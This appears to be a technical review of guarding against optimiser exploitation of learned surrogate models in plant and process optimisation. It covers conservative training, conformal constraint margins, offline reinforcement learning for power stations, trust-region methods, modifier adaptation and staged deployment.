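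1. Start from a batch of records and move each input uphill on the current model for 50 steps. The end points are inputs that the model probably overrates.
2. Adjust the weights to fit the records, lower the predictions at the end points and raise those at the records.
3. Repeat with the adjusted model, because its overrated inputs are now somewhere else.

The second step reduces the loss

$$\tfrac12\,E_{\text{records}}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(E_{\text{end points}}\big[\hat f(x)\big]-E_{\text{records}}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big),$$

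where $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism. A simplified case shows its effect. Suppose the model could take any value at each input independently and the end points stayed fixed. If $p(x)$ is the density of the records and $\mu(x)$ that of the end points, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\hat f(x)=y+\alpha\Big(1-\frac{\mu(x)}{p(x)}\Big).$$

The penalty lowers the prediction by $\alpha$ where the search ends twice as often as records occur, and raises it by $\alpha$ where the search never ends. With no records nearby, only the smoothness of the network stops the prediction from falling indefinitely. An engineer can therefore use a conservative model to rank settings, but not to forecast the efficiency the plant will reach.

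The right $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the output, so Trabucco and colleagues scale the outputs and limit the gap between the two average predictions instead of choosing $\alpha$ directly. Training then adjusts $\alpha$ to keep the gap within that limit. They used a limit of 0.5 for all tasks with continuous inputs.

The search for a recommendation starts from the best record and climbs for the same 50 steps as in training. This restriction matters because training lowers predictions only where its own searches have gone. If an engineer gave the finished network to a global solver with wide bounds, the solver could find overrated points that no training search had reached. The supporting theorem shows that, for a large enough $\alpha$ and under idealised assumptions about the network, the average prediction at the end points does not exceed their average true value, but a single recommendation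 can still be overrated.

### Flatter slopes and a second network

Robust model adaptation (*RoMA*; Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) changes the model's slope rather than its predicted values. It first trains a network to fit the records despite random noise in its inputs and the worst small change to its weights. Then, before each move in the search, it adjusts the weights slightly to flatten the slope at the current point while keeping the prediction there nearly the same.

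This works against sharp false peaks, which a small change in the inputs would remove. It works less well against the straight-line extrapolation of a ReLU network. In the made-up heat-rate example, flattening the line beyond the data might slow the search, but the search would still move in the wrong direction.

In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) do not change the learned model. They train a second network, the source critic, to give high scores to records and low scores to the optimiser's proposals. The uncertainty $u(x)$ is the average score of the records minus the score of $x$. The constraint $u(x)\le 0$ would require each proposal to look at least as typical as the average record. Because this constraint is hard to enforce directly, they turn it into a penalty and recalculate its weight $\lambda$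 during the search. When they fixed $\lambda$ instead, no single value was best on all eight test tasks.

One of these tasks is to design a molecule that dissolves more readily in oil than in water, with the score reduced for rings of atoms. Only 2.7% of the recorded molecules had two or more rings, and the learned model's RMSE was 25.5 on those, compared with 4.6 on the whole data set. An ordinary search produced a two-ring molecule that scored poorly. With the source critic, the search produced a long chain without rings that scored 22.1, about twice the best score among the recorded molecules.

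### The benchmark record from 2021 to 2024

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from Design-Bench, a set of design tasks involving proteins, materials and robots. In the original tests, each method proposed 128 designs and was scored on its best one. Trabucco and colleagues adjusted the scores for the range of each task and averaged them over seven tasks. Conservative training scored 0.985, compared with 0.750 for one ordinary network and 0.852 for the mean of an ensemble. It was also the only method to beat the best design in the dataset on every task. For the shape of a simulated robot called Ant, using the mean or the lowest prediction of an ensemble gave better designs than using a single network, but worse ones than the best in the dataset.

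On a similar set of six tasks, Yu and colleagues report average scores of 1.705 for robust model adaptation and 1.589 for conservative training, where 1 is the best record. These scores are for the best of 128 proposed settings, but nobody can try that many on a running plant and keep the best, so the median proposal is more informative. The median proposal from robust model adaptation scored 1.103 on average and beat the best record on three of the six tasks.

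Yao and colleagues compared 16 methods on eight tasks and let each method propose only one design, which is closer to an engineer's situation. The third column below counts the tasks on which a method's average result beat the best record. The last column gives the score on the Branin function, a standard test with two variables, where the best record scored −13.

| Method | Average rank | Beat the best record | Branin |
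|---|---|---|---|
| Source critic with Bayesian optimisation | 3.8 | 6 of 8 | −2.6 |
| Conservative training | 5.5 | 5 of 8 | −3,099 |
| Source critic with gradient ascent | 7.4 | 5 of 8 | −2.9 |
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 8.8 | 3 of 8 | −11.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 9.0 | 1 of 8 | −245 |
| Robust model adaptation | 9.4 | 0 of 8 | −32.7 |

Robust model adaptation performed best in its own paper but never beat the best record in this comparison. A rival method's developers ran the comparison, with different networks and a smaller search budget. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the set-up, and these results do not settle which method is best.

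Conservative training scored −3,099 on the Branin function, but scores inside the function's usual box cannot fall below about −308. The search must therefore have left the box, which is a simpler explanation for the result than a failure of pessimism. Restricting the search to the box would have prevented most of the loss.

In another task, the optimiser can change only the dose of a drug while the patient's characteristics stay fixed, much as a plant's optimiser can change the settings but not the weather. Gradient ascent alone scored 0.86, and the source critic with Bayesian optimisation scored 0.60. The scores varied widely between runs, but they fit the expectation that protection matters less with few decision variables.

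More recent work still treats the problem as open. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) warns that optimisers exploit errors beyond the training data, and lists conservative training among the ways to build safer surrogates. *Conservative quantum offline model-based optimization* (2025) adds the conservative penalty to models that run on quantum circuits and reports better results with the penalty than without it. This supports using some penalty, but does not show how the three methods rank. None of these benchmarks tests an operating plant, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the "true" scores in their tests came from simulators or other trained networks.

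### Margins for learned limits

A penalty on the objective does not protect a learned constraint $\hat g(x)\le 0$, such as an emission limit, because the optimiser often stops exactly at the predicted limit. The engineer can keep a margin $m$ by requiring

$$\hat g(x)\le -m.$$

Conformal calibration sets the margin $m$ from $N$ records not used in training. For each record, the engineer subtracts the predicted value from the measured one, then sorts the differences from smallest to largest. For an allowed failure rate of $\alpha$, $m$ is the difference at position $(1-\alpha)(N+1)$, rounded up. With 200 records and $\alpha=10\%$, this is the 181st difference. If $m$ is 4 mg/m³ and the emission limit is 50 mg/m³, the optimiser must keep the predicted emission at or below 46 mg/m³. For new records of the same kind, the measured value will exceed the prediction by more than $m$ at most 10% of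 the time, whatever the model.

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues, 2025) lets the margin vary with the settings. A second network $\hat u(x)$ predicts the size of the first network's error. The method divides each calibration error by $\hat u$, takes the appropriate quantile $q$ of these ratios, and uses $q\,\hat u(x)$ as the margin. The solver handles only two networks, however many records there are.

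#### What the guarantee covers

The optimiser chooses its point for its prediction, so the point is not a new record of the same kind. Ovalle and colleagues nevertheless state a theorem that any solution meets the true limit with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The theorem assumes that the interval $\hat g(x)\pm q\,\hat u(x)$ contains the true value equally often whether or not a point passes the constraint, both among points that truly meet the limit and among points that truly break it. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail if the feasible region favours places where the calibration does not hold.

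If a point passes the constraint but breaks the true limit, its whole interval lies on the permitted side and the true value lies on the other, so the interval cannot contain the true value. Yet the theorem assumes that the intervals of such points contain the true value at least 90% of the time (for $\alpha=10\%$). This assumption can hold only if no such point exists, which is a stronger claim than the one the theorem sets out to prove. The theorem therefore gives an engineer no independent assurance about the optimiser's choice.

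If the engineer calibrates separately on records that break the limit, at most 10% of new records that break it will pass. This doesn't cap the share of passing settings that break the limit. As a made-up worst case, suppose 850 of 1,000 possible settings break the limit and 85 of them pass. If 100 of the other 150 settings also pass, 46% of the passing settings break the limit. The optimiser can then favour the settings that break it if they cost less.

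#### What happened in the tests

The method did much better in practice than this worst case. Ovalle and colleagues optimised the design and operation of a simulated reactor that makes hydrogen and benzene from methane, with a learned constraint on minimum product flow. They also designed lowest-cost food baskets, with a learned constraint on how acceptable people would find them. They solved each problem with 100 random sets of costs and checked every solution against a reference model.

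| | Reactor | Food basket |
|---|---|---|
| Decision variables | 5 | 25 |
| Solutions with the conformal margin | Met the 90% and 95% targets with all four model types | Met both targets |
| Solutions with one model and no margin | Below 90% with every model type | Below 90% |
| Solutions with an ensemble constraint | Near 90% only with neural networks | Below 90% |
| Loss in objective value from the margin | About 7–8% | About 1% |

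Maragno and colleagues proposed the ensemble constraint, which requires most networks in a group to predict that a solution is feasible. On the reactor problem with neural networks, the conformal method was about a hundred times faster than the ensembles.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The reactor data came from points spread evenly over the range of each variable, so this case did not test what happens when the optimiser leaves a narrow band of plant data. All 100 problems also shared the same calibration data, so a lucky calibration would have helped them all. The reference for the food baskets was another neural network.

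For a plant, the margin is a sensible starting value inside a validity domain, and later measurements can show whether to widen it. The margin will probably also cause some loss in objective value, and a loss of 7–8% could be larger than the whole gain from optimising. If the learned model is poor, the margin may be so wide that the solver finds no feasible settings.

### Control policies trained in a learned simulator

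Some systems learn a control policy, a function that gives an action for every state of the plant. Reinforcement learning trains such a policy to earn a high total reward over time. Offline reinforcement learning uses only past records, often by fitting a simulator to them and training the policy in that simulator.

An error in the simulator then affects many steps. Suppose each prediction adds an error of $\varepsilon$ and the plant's dynamics multiply earlier errors by 1.1. After ten steps, the total error can reach

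$$\varepsilon\,(1+1.1+\dots+1.1^9)\approx 16\,\varepsilon.$$

Training also favours actions that lead to states where the simulator overestimates the reward, so it repeatedly exploits the simulator's errors over a sequence of decisions.

#### DeepThermal's safeguards

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) built such a system, *DeepThermal*, for coal-fired power stations. It uses one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors and recommends values for about 100 control variables, such as air valves. Its reward weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 0.2. The training method combines a hard limit with a penalty.

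The hard limit discards a simulated step if small random changes to its inputs change the simulator's output too much. This is a weak safeguard on its own, for the same reason that the perturbation check on a single recommendation is weak. It would accept the false optimum in the made-up heat-rate example.

The penalty covers that case. Another network estimates how densely the records fill the region around each simulated step. If the density $p$ is below a threshold $l_p$, the reward $r$ becomes

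$$\frac{r}{1+\kappa\,(l_p-p)}.$$

Zhan and colleagues used $\kappa=5$ in benchmark tests on simulated walking robots. At that value, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. Looser thresholds worked better in these tests when the simulator was accurate, and tighter ones worked better when it was not. An engineer therefore needs to know how well the simulator extrapolates before choosing the thresholds, but the plant's records cannot fully show this.

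Another network, the cost critic, predicts future violations of limits on load, pressure and temperature. Training keeps the expected weighted total of these violations below a set level. This discourages violations, but a single serious one is still possible. In operation, the policy only makes recommendations, and human operators decide how to adjust the plant. Zhan and colleagues designed the system to be retrained every few months as the equipment changes.

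#### Gains at two power stations

Zhan and colleagues report tests at two of the four stations that installed the system. In each test, operators followed the system's recommendations for one to two hours.

| Station | Load (MW) | Largest rise in efficiency (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 | 0.52 |
| Nanning | 290 | 0.31 |
| Nanning | 310 | 0.48 |
| Langfang | 200 | 0.65 |
| Langfang | 250 | 0.56 |
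| Langfang | 300 | 0.51 |

The operators could apply the advice, and efficiency rose in all six tests, which is much stronger evidence than a simulation. The size of the gain is less certain because each figure is the difference between the starting value and the highest later one. If efficiency readings fluctuated with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of ten independent readings would be about 0.3 points above average even without any improvement. The tests also had no comparison period without the advice.

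Other measurements also improved. In the 200 MW test, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, so less heat left through the chimney. This makes a real improvement more likely. However, plants often calculate boiler efficiency partly from the exhaust temperature, so the two measurements may not be independent.

Later publications add little about whether the gains lasted. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) repeats the Nanning figures. It also describes DeepMind's system for cooling Google's data centres, which predicts the effects of possible actions every five minutes and, among those that meet the safety constraints, picks the one with the lowest energy use. Zhan has also worked on data-centre cooling with offline reinforcement learning, in a paper that *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026) cites.

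### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Every measure of uncertainty here, except simple distances, comes from a model fitted to the same limited records as the predictions. Such a measure $u(x)$ can be too low, and an optimiser that minimises $\hat f(x)+\lambda u(x)$ will favour points where $u$ is too low, just as it favours points where $\hat f$ is too low.

A Gaussian process shows how one fitted number can cause this. At distance $d$ from a single exact record, a common form of the model gives the variance

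$$s^2\big(1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\big),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance far from any data and $\ell$ is the distance over which the output changes noticeably. At $d=1$, the variance is 63% of $s^2$ if $\ell=1$ but only 11% if $\ell=3$. If the records come from a calm period in which the output barely changed, the fit may choose too large an $\ell$, and the model will be too confident everywhere else.

Conformal calibration corrects the average size of the uncertainty estimate $\hat u(x)$ but not its local errors. The factor $q$ is the same for all settings, so if $\hat u(x)$ is ten times too low at one point, the margin there is ten times too small. Setting a minimum value for $\hat u$ in both the calibration and the optimisation prevents the margin from shrinking to nearly zero.

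The engineer can also keep a hard limit on how far the optimiser's settings may be from the recorded data. This limit does not depend on a trained network's confidence. If the prediction and the uncertainty estimate are both wrong within the limit, a measurement at or near the recommended settings can reveal the error.

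## Moving in small steps and checking against the plant

The safeguards described so far rely on existing records. If an engineer can also measure the plant at each recommended point, or run a simulator that is accurate enough to trust, they can use the result to test the learned model and correct it before the next recommendation. The model then has to be accurate only over one step.

### The trust-region algorithm

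A trust region limits the length of each step. Its radius $\Delta$ grows or shrinks with the model's success, whereas a validity domain stays where the records are. Let $f$ be the true quantity to minimise and $m$ the learned model. The algorithm starts from settings $x$ at which the plant has already run, and repeats six steps:

1. Minimise $m$ within a distance $\Delta$ of $x$, and call the result $\hat x$.
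2. Evaluate $f(\hat x)$ on the plant or the simulator.
3. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted one:
$$\rho=\frac{f(x)-f(\hat x)}{m(x)-m(\hat x)}.$$
4. Move to $\hat x$ if $\rho$ is high enough, and otherwise go back to $x$.
5. Enlarge $\Delta$ if $\rho$ is high, and shrink it if $\rho$ is low.
6. Add the new result to the data and refit $m$.

The thresholds vary. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) uses 0.2 and 0.8 in its numerical tests. If the ratio is below 0.2, the algorithm rejects the step and cuts the radius by 20%. If the ratio is above 0.8 and the step used the full radius, it enlarges the radius by 20%. Between the two thresholds, it accepts the step and leaves the radius unchanged.

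Suppose the turbine runs at an efficiency of 42.0%, and the engineer has scaled each setting to a range of 0 to 1. With these thresholds, two iterations might go as follows.

| | First iteration | Second iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Predicted gain (percentage points) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Measured gain (percentage points) | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Ratio | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| Decision | Go back to 42.0% | Stay at 42.27% |
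| Next radius | 0.16 | 0.19 |

An engineer could keep the measured gain of 0.10 points by setting the lower threshold at 0.1, but a gain that small could be measurement noise. The rejected trial is still useful because it adds a record where the model was too optimistic.

Going back after a bad trial also protects earlier progress. *On the Equivalence Between the Modifier-Adaptation and Trust-Region Frameworks* (Bunin, 2013) points out that if an algorithm always continues from its latest trial, a single bad trial can undo all earlier gains.

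### Why the model must match both value and slope

Shrinking the radius helps only if the model becomes reliable over short distances. In the made-up heat-rate example, the true curve is $8400+100(x-3)^2$ and the plant runs at $x=2$. A straight-line model that matches the curve's value (8,500 kJ/kWh) and slope (−200) at that point predicts a gain of $200\Delta$ for a step of length $\Delta$. The true gain is $200\Delta-100\Delta^2$, so the ratio of true to predicted gain is $1-\Delta/2$, which approaches 1 as the step shrinks.

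| Step length | Predicted gain (kJ/kWh) | True gain (kJ/kWh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 600 | −300 | −0.50 |
| 1.5 | 300 | 75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19 | 0.95 |

The step of 3 leads to $x=5$, which the trial shows is a false optimum. With a shorter step, the same crude model leads to a real improvement.

If the model had the correct value but a slope of +200, the optimiser would move in the wrong direction. The ratio would be $-1-\Delta/2$, which is negative for every step, so shrinking the step would not help.

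The same reasoning works for any smooth function. If the model matches the truth's value and slope at $x$, its error within the radius is at most $c\Delta^2$, where $c$ depends on how sharply the two functions curve. If the true slope at $x$ has size $s$, a short step in the best direction has a predicted gain of about $s\Delta$. The ratio therefore differs from 1 by at most about

$$\frac{c\Delta^2}{s\Delta}=\frac{c\Delta}{s},$$

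which goes to zero as the radius shrinks. As long as $s$ is not zero, a short enough step will pass the test, so the algorithm cannot get stuck at a point where the truth still slopes downhill.

Bunin states the full theorem, which also requires that the true function has limited curvature and a lower bound, and that each step achieves a sufficient share of the reduction available in the model. The true function's slope then tends to zero. This usually means a local minimum, but a better one may exist elsewhere. *Rigorous Surrogate-Based Optimization Strategies That Integrate Glass Box/Black Box Process Models* explains that, with constraints, a model with the right values at the solution guarantees only that the solution is feasible. The model's slopes must also be accurate to guarantee that the solution is optimal.

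If the simulator returns slopes, the engineer can correct any model by adding a constant and a linear term. Otherwise, the engineer has to fit a local model to points sampled close to $x$. For six inputs, a linear model needs at least 7 points and a full quadratic needs at least 28.

### Constraints and the trust-region filter

Process models often combine known equations with a few units that only a slow simulator can calculate. Eason and Biegler developed the trust-region filter for such problems in 2016 and 2018. It keeps the known equations and replaces only the simulator $d(w)$ with a local learned model $s(w)$, where $w$ are the simulator's inputs. At every step the solver satisfies the known equations and limits, but it uses the learned outputs to do so. The remaining error is

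$$\theta=\|s(w)-d(w)\|.$$

Each trial therefore has two scores, its cost and its error $\theta$. A low cost means little if $\theta$ is large, because the solver calculated the cost from outputs that do not match the simulator's. Adding the two scores together would make the result depend on the weight given to $\theta$, so the filter instead keeps a list of cost and error pairs from earlier iterations. It accepts a trial if, compared with each pair on the list, the trial is clearly better on at least one score.

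For example, suppose the list contains one pair, a cost of 100 and an error of 2. A trial with a cost of 95 and an error of 3 passes because its cost is lower, and one with a cost of 104 and an error of 1 passes because its error is lower. The filter rejects a trial with a cost of 103 and an error of 2.5 because both are higher. The first trial's saving may be false, but the algorithm stops only when $\theta$ is below a small tolerance, so its final solution cannot depend on a false saving.

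When no point within the radius satisfies both the known equations and the learned model, the algorithm refits the model and adjusts the radius until one does. Misener and Biegler note that the method converges to a local optimum of the true problem with any type of learned model, provided the simulator's outputs vary smoothly with its inputs.

The type of model affects how often the method succeeds in practice. *Trust-region Filter Algorithms utilising Hessian Information for Grey-Box Optimisation* (Hameed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 25 benchmark problems. The standard version solved 92% of them with Gaussian processes or with Taylor series (local models built from the simulator's exact slopes), and 80–84% with polynomials. Four new versions, which adjust the step limit in each direction to the curvature, solved every problem with Gaussian processes or Taylor series, but only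 72–84% with polynomials.

*A Trust-region Funnel Algorithm for Grey-Box Optimisation* (Hameed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the filter's list with a single upper limit on $\theta$ that can only fall. The table shows how many simulator runs each combination used on one test problem with nine variables. Every combination reached the same optimum.

| Local model | Runs with the funnel | Runs with the filter |
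|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50,412 | 36,724 |
| Full quadratic | 3,012 | 407,988 |
| Gaussian process | 204 | 204 |
| Taylor series | 14 | 14 |

If each run were a plant trial that took four hours to settle, 14 trials would take just over two days, 204 would take 34 days and 3,012 would take more than 16 months. The figure of 14 depends on exact slopes, which no plant provides.

Using the filter on a simulator is also safer than using it directly on the plant. While $\theta$ is above zero, a trial satisfies the limits only according to the learned model, so it may still breach them. A breach does no harm in simulation but could damage equipment on the plant.

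### Modifier adaptation

For the plant itself, process engineers developed modifier adaptation, which Bunin traces back to work by Roberts in 1978. It leaves the model unchanged and adds measured corrections to it. At the current settings $x_k$, the engineer measures the plant's cost $f$, its constraints $g_i$ and the slopes of both, then solves

$$\begin{aligned}\min_x\quad & \hat f(x)+\lambda_0^{\top}(x-x_k)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \hat g_i(x)+\varepsilon_i+\lambda_i^{\top}(x-x_k)\le 0,\end{aligned}$$

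with the corrections, or modifiers,

$$\varepsilon_i=g_i(x_k)-\hat g_i(x_k),\qquad \lambda_i=\nabla g_i(x_k)-\nabla\hat g_i(x_k),\qquad \lambda_0=\nabla f(x_k)-\nabla\hat f(x_k).$$

Each $\varepsilon_i$ shifts a predicted constraint to match its measured value, and each $\lambda$ changes the slope of a prediction to match the measured slope. The engineer applies the solution to the plant, measures again and repeats.

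Suppose that this process settles, so that solving the problem at some point $x^*$ returns $x^*$ again. Since $x^*$ solves the corrected problem, it satisfies that problem's first-order optimality conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions). There are then multipliers $\nu_i\ge 0$ such that

$$\nabla\hat f+\lambda_0+\sum_i\nu_i\,(\nabla\hat g_i+\lambda_i)=0,\qquad \nu_i\,(\hat g_i+\varepsilon_i)=0,\qquad \hat g_i+\varepsilon_i\le 0,$$

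with every function evaluated at $x^*$. Substituting the modifiers cancels every term with a hat:

$$\nabla f+\sum_i\nu_i\nabla g_i=0,\qquad \nu_i\,g_i=0,\qquad g_i\le 0.$$

These are the plant's own optimality conditions. The plant meets all its limits at $x^*$, and to first order no small permitted change would lower the cost. The conditions no longer contain the model, so the result holds even if the model's form is wrong. Refitting the model's constants after each measurement does not guarantee this.

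del Rio Chanona and colleagues use a small problem that makes a good illustration. The plant's cost is $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_1x_2$, and its limit is $1-x_1+x_2^2+2x_2\le 0$. The model leaves out the terms $x_1x_2$ and $2x_2$. With exact measurements and slopes, modifier adaptation would proceed as follows.

| Round | Settings $(x_1,x_2)$ | Plant cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own optimum | (1.00, 0.00) | 1.000 |
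| 1 | (0.15, −0.61) | 0.308 |
| 2 | (0.48, −0.31) | 0.176 |
| 3 | (0.32, −0.43) | 0.151 |
| 4 | (0.39, −0.38) | 0.146 |
| Plant's optimum | (0.37, −0.39) | 0.145 |

Four rounds remove almost all the loss, although the model never learns the missing terms.

The derivation assumes that the iteration converges, but it may not. Suppose a single setting $x$ has a true cost of $100(x-3)^2$ and the model's cost is $a(x-b)^2$, where $a>0$. Each round then multiplies the distance from the optimum by $1-100/a$. With $a=200$, the distance halves every round. With $a=40$, the model is too flat, which makes the steps too long, so the setting goes from 2 to 4.5 to 0.75 and keeps moving further from 3.

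To prevent this, engineers often apply only a fraction of each new correction. With $a=40$, applying half of each correction changes the multiplier from −1.5 to −0.25, and the settings go from 2 to 3.25 to 2.94. The fixed point stays the same, because the modifiers stop changing only when they equal the measured differences.

Bunin recommends adding a trust region instead. He shows that basic modifier adaptation without constraints is a trust-region algorithm with an unlimited radius that accepts every trial point. Limiting the radius and testing each point before accepting it gives the method the trust-region guarantee of convergence, at least when measurements are exact. His proof does not cover partial corrections, because the corrected model's slope then differs from the plant's.

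### Gaussian processes and safe exploration

Measuring slopes is the expensive part of modifier adaptation. del Rio Chanona and colleagues avoid separate slope measurements in each round by fitting Gaussian processes to the differences between the plant and a physical model, one for the cost and one for each constraint. A Gaussian process fitted to several past trials has a slope and a curvature as well as a value, so it can correct all three. It also gives a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for its correction. Within the trust region, the optimiser minimises

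$$\hat f(x)+\mu(x)-\beta\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean correction and $\beta$ sets how much the search explores.

The minus sign makes uncertain points more attractive, while the penalties in the previous section made them less so. Uncertainty is only a risk if nobody checks the recommendation, but if the engineer measures the result and can go back, an uncertain trial also provides information, and the radius limits the harm it can do. In the two-variable problem, the version without the exploration term could stop short of the optimum. With that term or a similar one, the method reliably found the optimum there and in a simulated photobioreactor with a dozen decision variables.

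Constraints need the opposite sign. An engineer who wants to explore without breaching a limit can require

$$\hat g(x)+\mu(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x)\le 0.$$

Suppose the emission limit is 50 mg/m³ and $\beta=2$. A point with a corrected prediction of 47 and a standard deviation of 2 is not permissible, because $47+2\times2=51$. A point nearer the settings the plant has already tried, with a prediction of 45 and a standard deviation of 1, is permissible, because $45+2\times1=47$. If measuring there lowers the standard deviation at the first point to 1 and leaves its prediction at 47, the first point becomes permissible too, because $47+2\times1=49$. The safe region therefore grows outwards from those settings.

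del Rio Chanona and colleagues describe this tightened constraint but leave it to future work. The algorithm they tested checks the real limits only after each trial. If the plant has broken a limit that the engineer marked as strict, the algorithm goes back to the previous settings. This may be acceptable for a product specification, since the operator can set aside an hour of poor product. It is not acceptable where one breach can cause damage.

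The tightened constraint is only as reliable as $\sigma$, which can be far too small. The first trials should therefore start well inside every limit and use a small radius, so that measurements can show whether $\sigma$ is too small before the plant gets close to a limit.

### Turning failed recommendations into training data

A bad trial in a simulator uses only computing time, so the engineer can let the optimiser search the whole permitted range and correct the model wherever it fails. Adding only the failed point may not be enough, since one record among a thousand hardly changes the fit. In *Simulator-based surrogate optimisation employing adaptive uncertainty-aware sampling*, Liu and Oliveira (2025) add groups of new points around the solver's best solutions and around the ten records where the network is least certain. They estimate this uncertainty by switching off random neurons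 and measuring how much the predictions vary.

Their main test minimises the highest temperature in a jet engine's turbine blade. The six inputs are two temperatures and four heat-transfer coefficients. They trained a ReLU network on 1,000 simulations and found its global minimum with a mixed-integer solver. They then simulated the solution, added points and retrained the network.

| Round | New simulations | Average test error | Error at the recommended point |
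|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 0.427% | 1.842% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.368% | 0.606% |
| 2 | 96 | 0.299% | 0.387% |
| 3 | 33 | 0.197% | 0.025% |

At the start, the error at the recommended point was more than four times the average test error, as expected if the optimiser exploits the model. After 429 more simulations, the error at the recommended point was well below the average.

The example is probably easy for the search. A blade should be coolest when the gas and the cooling air are as cold as the limits allow, so an engineer could guess much of the answer. The result is better evidence that resampling corrects the forecast than that it finds better designs.

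Liu and Oliveira also optimised a reformer, which makes hydrogen from natural gas, using only a fixed set of 2,800 simulations. They started with 1,000 of these and ended up using 1,158. The reported gap fell from 2.03% to 0.04%, but this is much weaker evidence because the gap here is between each prediction and the previous one, not between the prediction and the simulator's result.

The reformer test suggests that the solver's own solutions are not enough to learn from. When Liu and Oliveira left out the uncertain points, the method took 12 rounds instead of 4, and the final network fitted the data far worse.

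An engineer should also record the trials that return no number, like the failed simulations in the wing-design searches. A second model, trained to predict which designs will make the simulation fail, could steer the optimiser away from them.

### What each plant trial costs

All these results come from test functions and simulators, which leave out much of the difficulty of a trial on a real plant. Del Rio Chanona and colleagues say that real-time optimisation has undisputed benefits in the oil, gas and chemical industries, but that few plants use it, partly because it needs highly qualified engineers to maintain it.

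#### Noise

Suppose each efficiency reading has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of 0.14 points. If the predicted gain is 0.6 points, this noise gives the ratio a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the predicted gain is 0.1 points, the standard deviation is 1.4, and the result of the acceptance test is nearly random. In theory, steps should be smaller when the model is poor, but below a certain size the plant's response can't be distinguished from the noise. The engineer needs a minimum radius, or enough readings at each point to average out the noise.

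Slopes are even more sensitive to noise. In the two-variable problem, the readings have a standard deviation of 0.032. Changing one setting by 0.1 and dividing the difference in cost by 0.1 gives a slope with a noise error of 0.45, while the true slopes at the optimum are only 0.34 and −0.42. A larger change reduces the effect of noise but adds error because the cost curve bends more between the two points. The best compromise is a change of about 0.21, which still leaves a typical error of 0.30.

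#### Slope experiments and settling

Measuring the slopes for six settings in this way takes at least seven steady operating points. If the plant needs two hours to settle at each, one round of modifier adaptation takes 14 hours, and for most of that time the plant runs at settings chosen to provide information rather than to maximise profit.

Measuring before the plant settles gives biased results. If a plant approaches its new steady state exponentially with a time constant of one hour, only 63% of the change has occurred after an hour. The ratio of measured to predicted change is then 0.63, which makes an accurate prediction look mediocre. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025), on antibody production, also warns that data from a plant that has not settled bias the estimated slopes.

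One remedy is to estimate how far the plant still is from its steady state and subtract that from the measurement, as *Removing Time-Scale Separation in Feedback-Based Optimization via Estimators* (2025) proposes. This requires a model of how the plant responds over time. Dake and colleagues note that engineers prefer to wait for the steady state if disturbances change slowly compared with the settling time, because the steady-state problem takes less computation to solve.

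#### Drift

Conditions can change during a trial. Suppose warming weather lowers efficiency by 0.1 points every two hours, and the engineer tries new settings two hours after the first reading. If the true gain is 0.27 points, the engineer will measure only 0.17. To correct for this, the engineer can return to the original settings and take a third reading another two hours later. The two readings at the original settings average 0.1 points below the first, so comparing the trial with that average gives the correct gain of 0.27.

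Equipment changes more slowly, but the change can last. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026) concerns plants that separate gases with a solid adsorbent. It notes that water reduces the amount of carbon dioxide some adsorbents can hold, and that impurities such as hydrogen sulphide affect them over repeated cycles. A learned model has no physical constant for the adsorbent's capacity that an engineer could adjust, so it needs new data.

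The engineer must then decide which old records to keep. Del Rio Chanona and colleagues suggest keeping the most recent ones if the optimum is moving, and the ones nearest the current settings if the optimum is steady and the aim is to locate it precisely. They also advise against letting the radius shrink to zero, because the optimiser could then no longer follow a moving optimum.

Continuous experiments are not always worthwhile. In the antibody study, *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty*, the algorithm stops adapting once the process meets its constraints, because experiments are slow and expensive, and large-scale production needs stable conditions. The algorithm resumes adapting only when a monitor detects a new violation.

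## Putting recommendations into operation

An optimiser that does well in a few supervised trials still has to run every day, through sensor faults, new fuel and unfamiliar weather. Engineers can find many of the remaining problems while their consequences are small if they introduce the optimiser in stages, giving it more influence over the plant each time.

| Stage | What to measure | What should stop progress | What it cannot show |
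|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on past data | Prediction error on later weeks, share of hours with a feasible answer, predicted effect of each setting | Broken balances, effects with the wrong sign | How the plant would have responded to the recommended settings |
| Silent running beside operators | Missing or late data, jumps between successive recommendations, differences from operators' choices | Frequent failures to return an answer, constraints that forbid routine operation | Whether the controllers can hold the settings, and what they would gain |
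| Advice that operators approve | Measured gain against predicted gain, share of advice accepted, reasons for refusal | Gains far below the predictions, any unsafe recommendation | What would happen without the operators' judgement |
| Closed loop within limits | Gain against ordinary control, violations, returns to the fallback controller | More violations than under ordinary control | Rare events, and seasons or fuels not yet met |

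### Before the optimiser touches the plant

In a replay, the engineer steps through the old records in date order. At each date, the engineer trains the model only on earlier data, runs the optimiser for that day's conditions, and checks the result with the usual tests for a single recommendation. A replay can cover thousands of conditions, but the records contain the plant's response only to settings that somebody chose at the time.

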